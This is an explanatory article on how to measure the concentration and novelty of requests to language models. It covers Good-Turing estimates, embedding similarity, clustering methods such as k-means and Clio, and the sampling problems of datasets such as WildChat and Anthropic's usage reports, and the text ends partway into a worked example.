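# Measuring how concentrated and how novel the requests to language models are

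## What is being measured and why

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, receive many kinds of requests, some far more often than others. Providers and researchers try to measure, from samples of real traffic, how concentrated requests are in a few common kinds and how often a request comes in that resembles nothing in the sample so far. The statistics are much older than chatbots and have been used in other fields. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025) mentions ecologists who predict the number of butterfly species on an island from a small catch, and linguists who estimate how many words a writer knew but never used in print.

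Much of the interest in these numbers comes from a claim about how to make models behave well. The claim is that real requests are too varied for any list of rules or set of training examples to anticipate them all, so models will keep receiving requests that neither covers.

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest providers, have both published versions of this argument. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that "Rules often fail to anticipate every situation", and they generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. Anthropic's post announcing the document adds that models have to apply broad principles to cope with novel situations. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that real usage has a long tail of edge cases that only show up at scale, and that no training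 process covers everything. Both companies still see a use for rules. Askell and colleagues grant that clear rules make a model more predictable and its violations easier to spot, and OpenAI wants explicit policies partly so that the public has something definite to argue with. These statements are all qualitative, so one has to count requests to find out how long the tail is and how much of the traffic falls in it.

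Another, simpler reason to count requests is that a safety team cannot test for uses it has never heard of. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that automatically groups conversations by topic and shows analysts only the groups (since August 2026 the company has called it Anthropic Insights). In 1 million conversations with Claude, web and mobile app development made up over 10%, teaching and learning more than 7%, and business strategy and operations nearly 6%. Anthropic also found thousands of smaller groups, including dream interpretation, crossword hints and disaster preparedness. These may well form a long tail, but we can't tell from their number what share of all conversations they hold, which could be half or a twentieth.

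### Twenty requests

An invented sample is enough to fix the vocabulary. A *request* is whatever unit the analyst counts. It may be a single prompt, a whole conversation, or one API call (a message that a piece of software sends to the model), and since the choice changes the results, every figure needs its unit stated. Here a request is the first message of a conversation. Someone collects 20 of them from a general-purpose chatbot, reads them and sorts them like this:

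| Category | Requests |
| --- | --- |
| Fix a bug in a program | 6 |
| Reword an email | 4 |
| Explain a maths exercise | 3 |
| Translate a paragraph | 2 |
| Suggest dinner from what is in the fridge | 1 |
| Interpret a dream | 1 |
| Give a hint for a crossword clue | 1 |
| Draft the inscription for a gravestone | 1 |
| Reconstruct the rules of a half-remembered card game | 1 |

A *category* is a group of requests that the analyst treats as the same kind. This sample has nine categories and n = 20, where n is the number of requests. Categories that appear exactly once are *singletons*, and f1 is the number of singletons, so f1 = 5. Similarly, f2 is the number of categories that appear twice (only translation, so f2 = 1), f3 is the number that appear three times, and so on. As a check, multiplying each f by the number of times its categories appear and adding the results must give the sample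 size, and here 5×1 + 1×2 + 1×3 + 1×4 + 1×6 = 20.

*Concentration* is the share of requests that falls in the most common categories. Bug fixing, the largest category, has 6 of the 20 requests, so the top share is 30%. The three largest categories together have 65%. Either figure is a fair description if it comes with the number of categories included.

A distribution has a *heavy tail* when its rare categories together make up a substantial share of requests. The five singletons here make up 25%, nearly as much as bug fixing. But 20 requests are too few to show that the chatbot's whole traffic has a heavy tail, because a category that appears once in a small sample may not be rare in the whole traffic. A category that makes up 10% of the traffic has about a 27% chance of appearing exactly once in 20 requests.

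The *novelty rate*, which statisticians call the *missing mass*, is the probability that the next request, the 21st, belongs to none of the nine categories. It concerns requests outside the sample, so it has to be estimated. The standard method, the Good-Turing estimate, divides the number of singletons by the number of requests (f1/n), which gives 5/20, or 25%. A request can be new to the sample without being *uncovered*, which means that no existing rule or training example settles how the model should behave. For example, a request for a birthday poem would be new here, but existing examples may settle how to answer it.

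All of these numbers depend on *granularity*, meaning how finely the analyst divides requests into categories. Suppose three of the six bugs were in Python, two in JavaScript and one in SQL, and the analyst puts each language in its own category. The same 20 messages now fall into 11 categories, six of them singletons. The top share drops from 30% to 20% (email is now the largest category), and the estimated novelty rate rises to 30%.

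### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Nobody can sort a million requests by hand, so most studies let software judge which ones are alike. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with related meanings get similar lists. OpenAI's model text-embedding-3-small, for example, produces 1,536 numbers by default. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. *Cosine similarity* compares two arrows A and B by the angle θ between them:

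cos θ = (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results; the bottom divides out the lengths of the arrows. With two short lists, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, the similarity is 1×0.6 + 0×0.8 = 0.6. The measure can run from −1 to 1, but for text embeddings it falls between 0 and 1 in practice, according to *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), with values near 1 for texts that are close in meaning. An analyst then picks a cut-off. In Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, two prompts count as the same at 0.7 or above, a line that the staff drew after reading through examples. (Arena is a site where people put one prompt to two models and vote on the answers.)

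A high similarity score does not guarantee that two texts ask for the same thing. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.96 between two long sentences about Fulbright grants, one containing "may be available" and the other "may very well be available". Negating one of the sentences reverses its meaning but raises the similarity to 0.98. A small word in a long prompt can reverse the task in the same way. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) describes a more basic problem, which is that training can leave a degree of freedom in the embeddings that makes cosine similarities arbitrary even where the plain products A · B are well defined. Because the fault lies in the learned embeddings and not in the formula, an analyst has to check the scores against real pairs of requests for the embedding model in use.

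### Independent draws from a fixed distribution

Most methods for estimating novelty assume that the requests are an *independent sample from a fixed distribution*. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes the problem as finding the chance that the next ball drawn from an urn of coloured balls has a colour nobody has drawn yet. Here the balls are requests and the colours are categories. The distribution is the proportion of balls of each colour, which the analyst does not know. "Fixed" means that these proportions do not change during the drawing, and "independent" means that the balls already drawn do not affect which ball comes next.

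Under this assumption, a category with share p of the traffic is absent from one draw with probability 1 − p, and from all n draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Cui (2026), in *The Statistical Compass*, works through the easiest case, in which K categories are all equally likely and the expected number still unseen after n draws is K(1 − 1/K)ⁿ. With 100 categories, a sample of 100 draws is expected to miss about 37 of them.

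Real traffic violates both parts of the assumption. People who dislike an answer often send the same message again, and a new model or a news story can change what people ask about. Both happened on Arena. During one week in August 2024, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o coincided with a rush of people asking how many r's are in "strawberry". The resulting error can be large in a small sample. If the dreamer and the crossword solver in the table had each sent their message twice, n would be 22 and f1 would be 3, and the estimated novelty rate would fall from 25% to 14%, even though nobody had asked for anything different.

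### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The share of requests in the common categories, the probability that the next request comes from a new category, and the number of categories not yet seen are separate quantities, and knowing one does not give the others. Suppose that 80% of requests on each of two services are for help with code. The other 20% splits evenly among four categories on service A, with 5% each, and among 200 categories on service B, with 0.1% each. If an analyst draws 20 requests at random from each service, the chance that the next request comes from a category not yet seen is, on average, about 7% on service A and 20% on service B.

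On service A, each small category is missing from the sample of 20 requests with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so on average 1.4 of the four remain unseen. Each carries 5% of the traffic, so the chance that the 21st request is of a new kind is about 7%. On service B, each small category is missing with probability 0.999²⁰, or about 0.98, so on average about 196 of the 200 remain unseen. Their combined share of the traffic, and therefore the chance of a new kind on the 21st request, is almost 20%.

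| After 20 requests (averages) | Service A | Service B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the most common category | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the next request is of a new kind | 7% | 20% |
| Categories not yet seen | 1.4 | 196 |

In general, the expected novelty rate is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all categories, and the expected number of unseen categories is the sum of (1 − p)ⁿ. The extra factor p weights each unseen category by its share of traffic, whereas the count weights them all equally. Many very rare categories can therefore greatly increase the count while barely changing the novelty rate. If service B's tail consisted of 2,000 categories with 0.01% of traffic each, the chance that the next request belongs to a new category would still be about 20%, but the expected number of unseen categories would be 1,996.

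The literature sometimes confuses the two. Schmitz and Rahmann describe 1 − f1/n as the proportion of species represented in the sample and then, as if this were equivalent, give f1/n as the probability that the next individual belongs to an unseen species. The two quantities differ widely on service B, where a sample of 20 typically contains about five of the 201 categories, or 2.5%, but those five account for about 80% of the traffic. Microbiologists have had the same problem with DNA sequences, which they sort into groups that stand in for species. *Status of the Archaeal and Bacterial Census* therefore reports both 1 − singletons/sequences, for the chance that a new sequence belongs to a known group, and 1 − singletons/groups, for how completely the groups have been sampled. The 20 invented requests score 75% on the first and 44% on the second.

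The number of unseen categories is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate, as the two versions of service B show. Whether the tail has 200 categories or 2,000, a sample of 20 will usually contain about 16 requests for help with code and about four singletons, so the sample can't show which version it came from. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from language models, with answers in place of requests. It takes 15 answers to one question about oil producers, which fall into six groups by meaning, three of them singletons. It sets the true missing mass at 0.21, spread over 21 unseen meanings of 0.01 each. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is 3/15 = 0.20, which is very close, but a standard formula for the number of unseen meanings gives 2.25 instead of 21.

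Ecologists have largely accepted this limit. According to *Constructing a lower-bound estimate of the global number of insect species*, when many rare species remain undetected, even the most powerful methods can't accurately estimate the total, though they can give an accurate lower bound. The best-known result on vocabulary is also a lower bound. Shakespeare's known works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 twice. Cui recounts that the statisticians Efron and Thisted concluded that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 more. Estimates of how many kinds of request a chatbot has yet to receive are likely to be lower bounds too.

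## Choosing and cleaning the sample of requests

An analyst who wants real requests can download a public dataset of conversations or use the tables that providers publish about their own traffic. The public datasets contain the conversations themselves, so anyone can sort them and count the singletons, but the people in them are unusual. The providers' tables describe the customers of a large commercial service, but they leave out the rarest categories, which an analyst needs to estimate novelty.

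### Public datasets

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the conversations in *WildChat* by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without an account, to anyone who agreed to have their chats published. The dataset's first release has 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, collected between April 2023 and May 2024. The team removed names, phone numbers and other personal details, but kept sexual and otherwise toxic messages. It also held back 14,743 conversations for WildBench, a benchmark of challenging tasks. The service ran on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and so mostly attracted developers and other people in IT, according to *Speaking the Right Language* (2025).

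Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a set of one million conversations held from April to August 2023 on their website, where people could chat with 25 models free and without registering. They describe most of their users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. When they grouped a sample by topic, some groups were full of near-identical messages that scripts had probably submitted, and they warn that the result "might not reflect the real-world topic distributions". They deliberately kept the duplicates and the unsafe conversations, but tried to remove every conversation containing personal information, which may have reduced the number of CVs, letters and medical questions.

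LMSYS-Chat-1M mixes ordinary chats with early Arena battles because the same website hosted both. People in a battle are there to compare models, and they tend to have short conversations. A separate release of 33,000 Arena conversations averages 1.2 turns (a turn is one message and its answer), against 2.0 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 2.5 in WildChat. The interface also affects what people ask. *Search Arena* (2025) covers 24,000 conversations with models that can search the web, and its average prompt is about a tenth as long as WildChat's, because people more often want a current fact.

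### WildChat against Bing Copilot

WildChat has since grown into WildChat-4.8M, which runs to July 2025. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared it with 2024 conversations from Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine. They used a language model to assign each conversation to one of 30 subject areas. The table gives the share of conversations in some of these areas for people who were active on ten days or fewer.

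| Subject area | Bing Copilot | WildChat-4.8M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming and scripting | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Home and auto | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Travel and tourism | 3.2% | 0.6% |

To sum up such differences in one number, Hicke and Tomlinson used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a subject has share p in one dataset and q in the other, and m is the average of p and q, the divergence is

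½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

with the sums running over all subjects. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The divergence between WildChat and Copilot's least active users was 0.28 for subject areas, and 0.34 for a second sorting by what the user was trying to do. With Copilot's most active users it fell to 0.19 and 0.26. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat is heavily skewed towards proficient "power" users and does not represent typical use.

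I would be careful with the word "typical", since Copilot has a slant of its own.

Between half and two thirds of the Copilot conversations were simple look-ups of the kind people put to a search engine, and the study covers only Copilot's English interface. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), by contrast, says that public datasets lean towards more casual use. WildChat could easily be both more technical than Copilot and more casual than Claude, since computing and mathematical tasks make up 36% of conversations in Anthropic's August 2025 sample.

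WildChat-4.8M also contains a lot of automated traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson call a conversation templated if at least 100 conversations open with the same 500 characters. They found 774 such templates, which account for 39% of the dataset. The most common one, instructions for a playful persona in a gaming group's chat, occurs 200,698 times. Most of this traffic arrived after September 2024, so they excluded the later months from their main analysis.

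Whether to delete templates depends on the question, because they are real work for the model but show little about the variety of things people want. The choice has a large effect on the novelty rate. Suppose all copies of a template fall in the same category, so that no templated conversation is a singleton. Deleting the templates then removes 39% of n and none of f1, so f1/n rises by at least 64%, for example from 5% to 8.2%.

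### Anthropic's usage reports

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) is the September 2025 edition of Anthropic's series on how people use Claude. It uses a million conversations from the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, the company's chat service, drawn over one week in August. It also uses a million records from business customers of the API, drawn from a pool that made up about half of that traffic. Software sorted both samples into a fixed list of job tasks (O*NET, a US catalogue of occupations) and into clusters built from the requests themselves, and only the resulting tables are available to outsiders.

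| Source | Who is in it | What is missing | Can outsiders read the conversations? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildChat, first release | Users of a free service on Hugging Face | Personal details; 14,743 conversations kept for a benchmark | Yes |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, including Arena battles | Mostly hobbyists and researchers | Conversations with personal information | Yes |
| Claude.ai, August 2025 | Free and Pro users | Flagged conversations; small categories | No |
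| Anthropic's API, August 2025 | Customers with about half of API usage | Other customers; small categories | No |

### What counts as one request

The first release of WildChat contains about 1.04 million conversations, made up of about 2.64 million turns, and either count could serve as the sample size. Counting conversations hides some variety, because a conversation gets a single label even if the user moves from a spreadsheet formula to a wedding speech. Counting turns includes follow-ups such as "make it shorter", which aren't independent draws because they depend on earlier turns.

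Each API record in Appel and colleagues' sample is one prompt with its response, and some come from the middle of a session. A session of 40 calls therefore contributes, on average, 40 times as many records as a session of one call. Anthropic (2026) adds in its March 2026 edition that Claude Code, its programming tool, splits coding work into smaller API calls, which the classifier labels as distinct tasks.

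The 20 invented requests show how this affects a count. Suppose a coding tool makes five calls for each of the six bug fixes: one each to search the files, read the error log, edit the code, run the tests and write a summary. Suppose also that each kind of call becomes its own category.

| | One job is one request | One call is one request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests (n) | 20 | 44 |
| Categories | 9 | 13 |
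| Share of the largest category | 30% | 14% |
| Share of all coding work | 30% | 68% |
| Singletons (f1) | 5 | 5 |
| Estimated novelty rate (f1/n) | 25% | 11% |

Coding now dominates the traffic, yet it looks less concentrated overall, and the novelty rate has fallen by more than half. Anthropic saw something similar in its API data between November 2025 and February 2026, when coding's share grew but concentration in the top tasks stayed roughly flat. The novelty rate can also rise, because one unusual job split into five unusual steps would add five singletons instead of one.

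### Privacy floors

A very small category could identify the person behind it, so Anthropic sets a *privacy floor*, the minimum number of conversations and accounts that a category must have before the company publishes it. In the September 2025 report, the general floor was 15 conversations and 5 accounts, which applied to categories such as countries and combinations of a country and a task. Clusters built from the requests needed at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts. Anthropic also applies minimum sizes to the tasks on its fixed list, because it treats them as clusters too, according to *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025).

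In a sample of one million conversations, the floor of 500 conversations per cluster is 0.05% of traffic. On a service with 100 million conversations a week, that share would be 50,000 conversations. The floor also limits the published table to 2,000 clusters at any one level of detail, however many Anthropic finds, because a million conversations can fill at most 2,000 clusters of 500.

A singleton has only one conversation, so it never gets a row in the tables, and nobody outside Anthropic can compute f1/n from them. At best, the tables give an upper limit. If the published categories cover 90% of the sample, all the singletons are in the other 10%, so f1/n is between 0 and 10%. The label for this remainder, "not_classified", covers both rows that Anthropic withheld for privacy and rows that it could not classify, according to the data notes on a copy hosted by Baselight.

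The main texts of the March and June 2026 reports do not give a floor, so anyone using a later edition will need to look up the floor for that release. The floors are likely to rise. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a test in which privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried to identify users from published clusters. They failed, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic now plans to raise its minimums "substantially" in future studies.

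A provider could publish the missing numbers without publishing the categories by counting f1 and f2 before applying the floor and releasing only those totals, which identify no topic or person. The appendix gives some reason to think this would be acceptable. Readers can sometimes work out a suppressed count by elimination (if 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 medium, one must show high), and Anthropic does not regard that as a privacy harm in itself.

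### Repeats by one user

Requests from the same person resemble each other. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Copilot users and found that their habits hardly changed, and that the number of different subjects and purposes per person fell by about 10–30% over time. In a much more extreme case of repetition, Zhao and colleagues found one jailbreak prompt (a text meant to bypass a model's restrictions) 3,903 times in WildChat, from only 211 users.

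Requests from the same user are often correlated, so a sample with several requests per user contains less information than the same number of independent requests. For the share of a single category, a standard approximation for the effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of requests, m is the number of requests per user and ρ is the correlation between two requests from the same user. With 1,000 requests, ten per user and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is about 270.

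One remedy is to draw a single request at random from each user. This removes the dependence between requests from the same user, but the result then describes a request from a randomly chosen user rather than a randomly chosen request. The two differ if heavy users ask for different things from other users, as they do on Copilot. A compromise is to cap how much each user contributes. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic linked survey answers to usage and took at most 20 sessions per person.

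An analyst can also keep every request and resample by user to estimate the uncertainty of the result. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws users with replacement until the new sample has as many users as the old one. It works for the share of a large category but badly for singletons, because only about 37% of users are drawn exactly once, and when a user is drawn twice, all of that user's singletons become categories seen twice. Leaving out a random tenth of the users at a time and checking how much f1/n changes is safer. Counting the categories that only one user asked about also helps, because a category can have many requests that all come from the same person, such as nine questions about an obscure card game.

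All of this requires knowing who sent each request. Zheng and colleagues list no user identifier among the record fields of LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat includes scrambled IP addresses, but these are only a rough substitute, because several people can share an address and one person's address can change mid-conversation.

Appel and colleagues sampled conversations without regard to user, and say that in Anthropic's past work, stratifying by user did not substantively change the results. This is plausible for the large categories on Claude.ai. If a provider samples one conversation in 100, a person who had ten conversations in the sampled week has a 0.4% chance of appearing more than once. But their statement is about chat conversations, and a single API customer's software can send the same kind of call all day. They also don't say whether f1 was among the results compared, and a few busy accounts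 can strongly affect a small slice of the data. In the same report, Utah ranked second in use per person among US states and Washington, DC, and a notable part of its traffic looked like possible coordinated abuse, though Appel and colleagues ran checks and believe that it did not drive their results.

### Flagged conversations

Appel and colleagues sampled only Claude.ai conversations that Anthropic had not flagged as potential violations of its rules. That is reasonable for a study of the economy, but it is a serious gap for anyone studying whether some requests fall outside what rules cover. The flagged conversations probably include many of the hard cases, such as a chemistry question that could come from a student or a poisoner, or a violent scene in a novel. We could not infer how novel those cases are from a low novelty rate in the remaining conversations.

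The size of the gap depends on which software does the flagging. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers over WildChat. At least one flagged 10.46% of user messages, but the two agreed on only 3.73%. When the team checked messages that only one had flagged, most were toxic. Removing flagged conversations can raise or lower the novelty rate. Removing copied jailbreak prompts raises it because they are highly repetitive, while removing unusual borderline requests lowers it.

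Researchers who work with public data often make similar cuts. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started from 478,498 English conversations in WildChat, dropped immediate refusals, adversarial and explicit conversations, and inputs too ambiguous to categorise, then sampled 100,000 of the rest. These cuts may do little harm in that paper, which studies failures that users don't complain about. But a study of novelty would lose some of the best candidates for a new category if it dropped inputs that are hard to categorise.

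### What a published measurement must disclose

- The service, the plans or customers included, and the dates.
- What counts as one request, and whether a record can come from the middle of a session.
- The number of requests, the number of users, and the share of requests from the heaviest users.
- Any cap or weighting by user.
- Every filter (templates, duplicates, flagged conversations, personal information, unclassifiable inputs) and the share of requests that each one removed.
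- The privacy floor in conversations and accounts, and the share of requests below it, kept separate from requests that the software could not classify.
- f1 and f2, counted before the floor applies.

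## Sorting requests into categories

An analyst must decide which requests are of the same kind before counting f1 or f2. Doing this with software means choosing which text to compare, turning it into embeddings, grouping the embeddings, naming the groups and checking the result. Each step can move requests between common and rare categories, and some grouping methods produce almost no singletons.

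### Which text to embed

A prompt often contains much more than the request. Someone may open with "Act as a career coach", ask for a shorter cover letter and paste the letter underneath, and an embedding of the whole prompt reflects all three parts. Requests to summarise an article on beekeeping and to summarise a tax ruling may therefore fall in different clusters, while a request to translate the beekeeping article may fall close to the request to summarise it. Prompts that start with the same 100 words of instructions also have similar embeddings, whatever task follows.

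Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2025), in *Show or Tell?*, separated these parts in 211,414 requests from WildChat. They put every word into exactly one of four classes:

- request content, which is what the user wants done
- context, such as a pasted article
- role, which is who the model should act as
- expression, which is the remaining phrasing, such as "can you help me to"

A person labelled a small batch, and two language models learned from it and labelled a new batch. The team accepted the larger model's labels where the two models agreed, and the person decided the rest. After three rounds and 762 examples, the smaller model labelled everything else. Fewer than 0.5% of its answers were badly formatted, but this figure doesn't measure how often it put words in the wrong class.

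To study how people phrase requests, Zhu and colleagues embedded the expressions and replaced the other parts of each prompt with placeholders. An analyst sorting requests by task would instead embed the request content. Zhu and colleagues also found that long-term users started with bare requests and later added more context. An analyst who embedded whole prompts could mistake that added context for a change in what people want.

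The content of a request is sometimes not enough to categorise it. "Summarise this" is the same request whether the pasted text is a novel or a patient's medical record, but a rule may treat the two differently. The dataset also leaves out direct questions, such as who the third US president was, so a count of its singletons would miss the rare questions. This exclusion and a spam filter account for most of the drop from the 317,373 first messages that the team began with to the 211,414 requests in the dataset.

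### K-means

K-means, the most popular clustering method, requires the analyst to choose the number of clusters, k, in advance. The algorithm places k centres among the embeddings and assigns each request to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the mean of its requests and reassigns the requests, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to minimise the total squared distance between requests and their centres.

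In 2023, Zheng and colleagues used k-means to get an overview of LMSYS-Chat-1M. They took the user prompts from 100,000 English conversations, dropped those shorter than 32 or longer than 1,536 characters, and sorted the rest into 20 clusters. Five of the clusters were about coding and software, and three contained unsafe requests. This gives a reasonable picture of the common topics, but it can't show the tail of rare ones. At most 19 of the 20 clusters could have held a single prompt, so f1/n would have been close to zero whatever people had asked. Sorting about 440,000 first prompts from WildChat into 60 clusters has the same limitation, since the average cluster holds more than 7,000 prompts.

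Choosing a larger k helps only in part, because k-means tends to even out the sizes of clusters. He (2024), in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means*, explains why with the case of two clusters. Minimising the total squared distance is then equivalent to maximising

N₁ N₂ ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²

where N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the clusters and μ₁ and μ₂ are their centres. For a given distance between the centres, this is largest when the clusters are equal in size.

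If 990 of 1,000 requests are about code and 10 are about gravestones, N₁N₂ is 9,900 for the correct split and 250,000 for a split into two halves of 500. K-means therefore chooses the correct split only if its centres are about five times as far apart as those of the two halves. If the halves have centres 0.5 apart, the centres of the gravestone and coding requests would need to be 2.5 apart, but embeddings of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. K-means would instead cut the coding requests in two and put the gravestones in with one of the halves.

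Xiong, Wu and Chen (2006), in *K-means clustering versus validation measures*, used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean, to measure how much k-means evens out cluster sizes. In their experiments, the coefficient for k-means clusters was roughly 0.3 to 1.0. By comparison, it is about 5.3 for 1,000 categories in which the second-largest is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third the size of the largest, and so on. Clusters with a coefficient of 0.3 to 1.0 would make such traffic look far less concentrated than it is. The experiments are older than modern text embeddings, so the exact range may not apply to requests, but He's argument doesn't depend on the kind of data.

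Whether cluster sizes even out depends on the method. Average linkage, which repeatedly merges the two clusters whose members are closest on average, produces much more uneven sizes. In *A Data Distribution View of Clustering Algorithms*, Wu, Chen and Xiong (2009) report a coefficient of variation of about 1.0 to 2.5 for its cluster sizes.

Cluster sizes also give some indication of how far to trust the clusters. According to *Consistency and inconsistency in k-means clustering* (2025), all the clusters are meaningful if their sizes are roughly balanced. If a few are moderately small, the analyst can discard those and keep the rest, but a single extremely small cluster can mean that none of them is meaningful. "Meaningful" here means only that a cluster's centre is close to one that k-means would find with unlimited data. The cluster may still not match any category that a person would recognise.

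A common remedy is to start with many more clusters than there are real groups and then merge neighbouring ones, as *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) recommends. This can recover categories of moderate size, but it does little for categories with only one request, because a million requests in 5,000 clusters still average 200 per cluster.

### Density-based clustering

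Density-based methods such as HDBSCAN group requests that lie close together and are separated from other groups by sparse regions. The analyst sets a minimum cluster size but not the number of clusters, which depends on the data. The software labels requests in the sparse regions as noise and doesn't assign them to a cluster.

Clustering that labels outliers as noise keeps rare requests out of the large clusters, but the noise can contain one-of-a-kind requests, small groups below the minimum cluster size, and ordinary requests with odd wording. If the minimum is five and 3,000 of 10,000 requests are labelled noise, treating the noise as one category gives no singletons and an estimated novelty rate of 0%, while treating each noise request as its own category gives 3,000 singletons and a rate of 30%. To narrow this range, the analyst can draw a few hundred noise requests at random, look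 at the nearest neighbours of each, and count how many have no match in the full sample.

### Linking by a similarity threshold

The analyst can also pick a threshold, link every pair of requests whose cosine similarity reaches it, and treat each connected group as a category. A request with no links is a singleton. New categories can keep appearing as the sample grows, so this method suits the Good-Turing estimate better than k-means does.

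The main weakness of linking requests whose similarity exceeds a threshold is chaining, where a series of links joins requests that have little in common. If three embeddings point at 0°, 40° and 80°, neighbouring embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the outer two have only 0.17. A threshold of 0.7 still puts all three in one category. In the same way, a birthday poem might be linked to a retirement speech through a birthday speech. *Clustering* (2018) warns that linking can put very distant points in the same cluster and produce clusters of extremely unequal size. Larger samples make chaining worse because every additional request can link two groups. A threshold that works well on 1,000 requests may merge much of the traffic in a sample of a million.

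Analysts can prevent chains by requiring every pair of requests within a category to reach the threshold. But, as *Clustering* also describes, this stricter rule can separate very similar requests and so create singletons that aren't really unusual.

### Clio's summaries, clusters and hierarchy

Anthropic's Clio embeds a summary of each conversation instead of the full text. In the version Anthropic described in 2024, a small Claude model summarizes the user's overall request in at most two sentences and leaves out personal details. Pasted articles and stock openings therefore influence the clusters much less.

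K-means then sorts the summaries into base clusters, which can number many thousands. Anthropic doesn't publish k, the number of clusters, because people could use it to work out how much coordinated abuse could occur without showing up as its own cluster. A larger Claude model names the clusters, and Clio drops those below the privacy floor.

The larger model also arranges the clusters into a hierarchy. For each new level, Clio collects similar clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, and the model proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood. It then removes duplicates and assigns every cluster to the broader category that fits best. The analyst decides roughly how many categories each level should have. With n_base base clusters, n_top categories at the top and L levels, each level has

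(n_top / n_base)^(1/(L − 1))

times as many categories as the level below. For 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, the factor is 0.1, so the middle level should have about 100 categories. The model may propose between half and one and a half times the target.

Analysts largely choose the number of top-level categories, and their choice affects how concentrated requests appear. For instance, the share of web and mobile app development in Anthropic's 2024 sample would probably have been different if the analysts had asked for half as many top-level categories. Several base clusters can also describe the same behaviour, as Anthropic notes, so one common category can look like a few smaller ones.

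An unusual request usually ends up in the nearest cluster. One person in WildChat wanted to create a father character in a Minecraft mod, and Clio put the conversation in a base cluster for general video game development. That is a sensible place for it, but nobody could tell from the cluster how many people had asked for a father character. Anthropic acknowledges that Clio may group rare topics poorly and isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

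### A fixed list

A model can assign each request to a category from a list written in advance, as Appel and colleagues did with the O*NET job tasks. Because the categories stay the same from one sample to the next, a fixed list works well for comparing services or following a single task over time.

A fixed list of categories is unsuitable for measuring novelty because it can't grow. Once all of Hicke and Tomlinson's 30 subject areas have appeared in a sample, no later request can count as new. The accumulation curve (the number of distinct categories found so far) then stays flat, which shows only that every category has already appeared. If the list consists of job tasks, a request to interpret a dream may not fit any of them, so the classifying model must either assign it to an unsuitable category or leave it unclassified. The share of unclassified requests is worth publishing because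 a rise in it may be the only sign that people have started to ask for something new.

### Naming and checking the groups

Cluster names usually describe typical members. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 name each of their 20 clusters from the 100 prompts closest to its centre, so unusual prompts near the edge had no influence on the name. Clio gives its naming model 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside it. The random sample is more representative of the cluster, and the outside summaries show how it differs from its neighbours, but a sample of 50 will still usually miss a rare request in a cluster of several hundred.

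Repeated prompts from one user can also make categories misleading. Among 60 clusters of WildChat prompts, some looked coherent mainly because a few heavy users had sent many similar prompts.

To test Clio, Anthropic staff reviewed 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. They also read 200 summaries and judged 96% accurate. The main error was that summaries of long conversations left out some of the user's requests, so an unusual request in the middle of a coding session could be lost before clustering begins.

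The second test used 19,476 synthetic conversations in 15 languages. The team chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and Claude generated narrower subcategories and then conversations for each. Clio summarised the conversations and grouped them into base clusters without access to the categories. The team then gave Clio the 20 categories, and it assigned each base cluster to one. This put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a second set of conversations, about harmful topics and with 18 categories, 84% were placed correctly.

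This is good evidence that Clio can recover known, broad topics. The categories were large, averaging about 970 conversations each, and the team scored only the broad level. If Clio had merged a question about the S&P 500 with one about pensions, both would still have counted as correct because both belong to financial planning. The team did not measure whether categories of one, two or five conversations stayed separate, so a system could score 94%, or even 100%, while merging every rare topic into a larger one.

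The team also ran Clio without giving it the 20 categories, and judged the result by eye. Most groups were sensible, but Clio put a significant part of the geopolitics questions in a category that also covered troubleshooting technology.

### The same 10,000 requests at three thresholds

When a method can produce singletons, their number also depends on the threshold for linking requests. In this invented example, an analyst links the same 10,000 requests at three thresholds.

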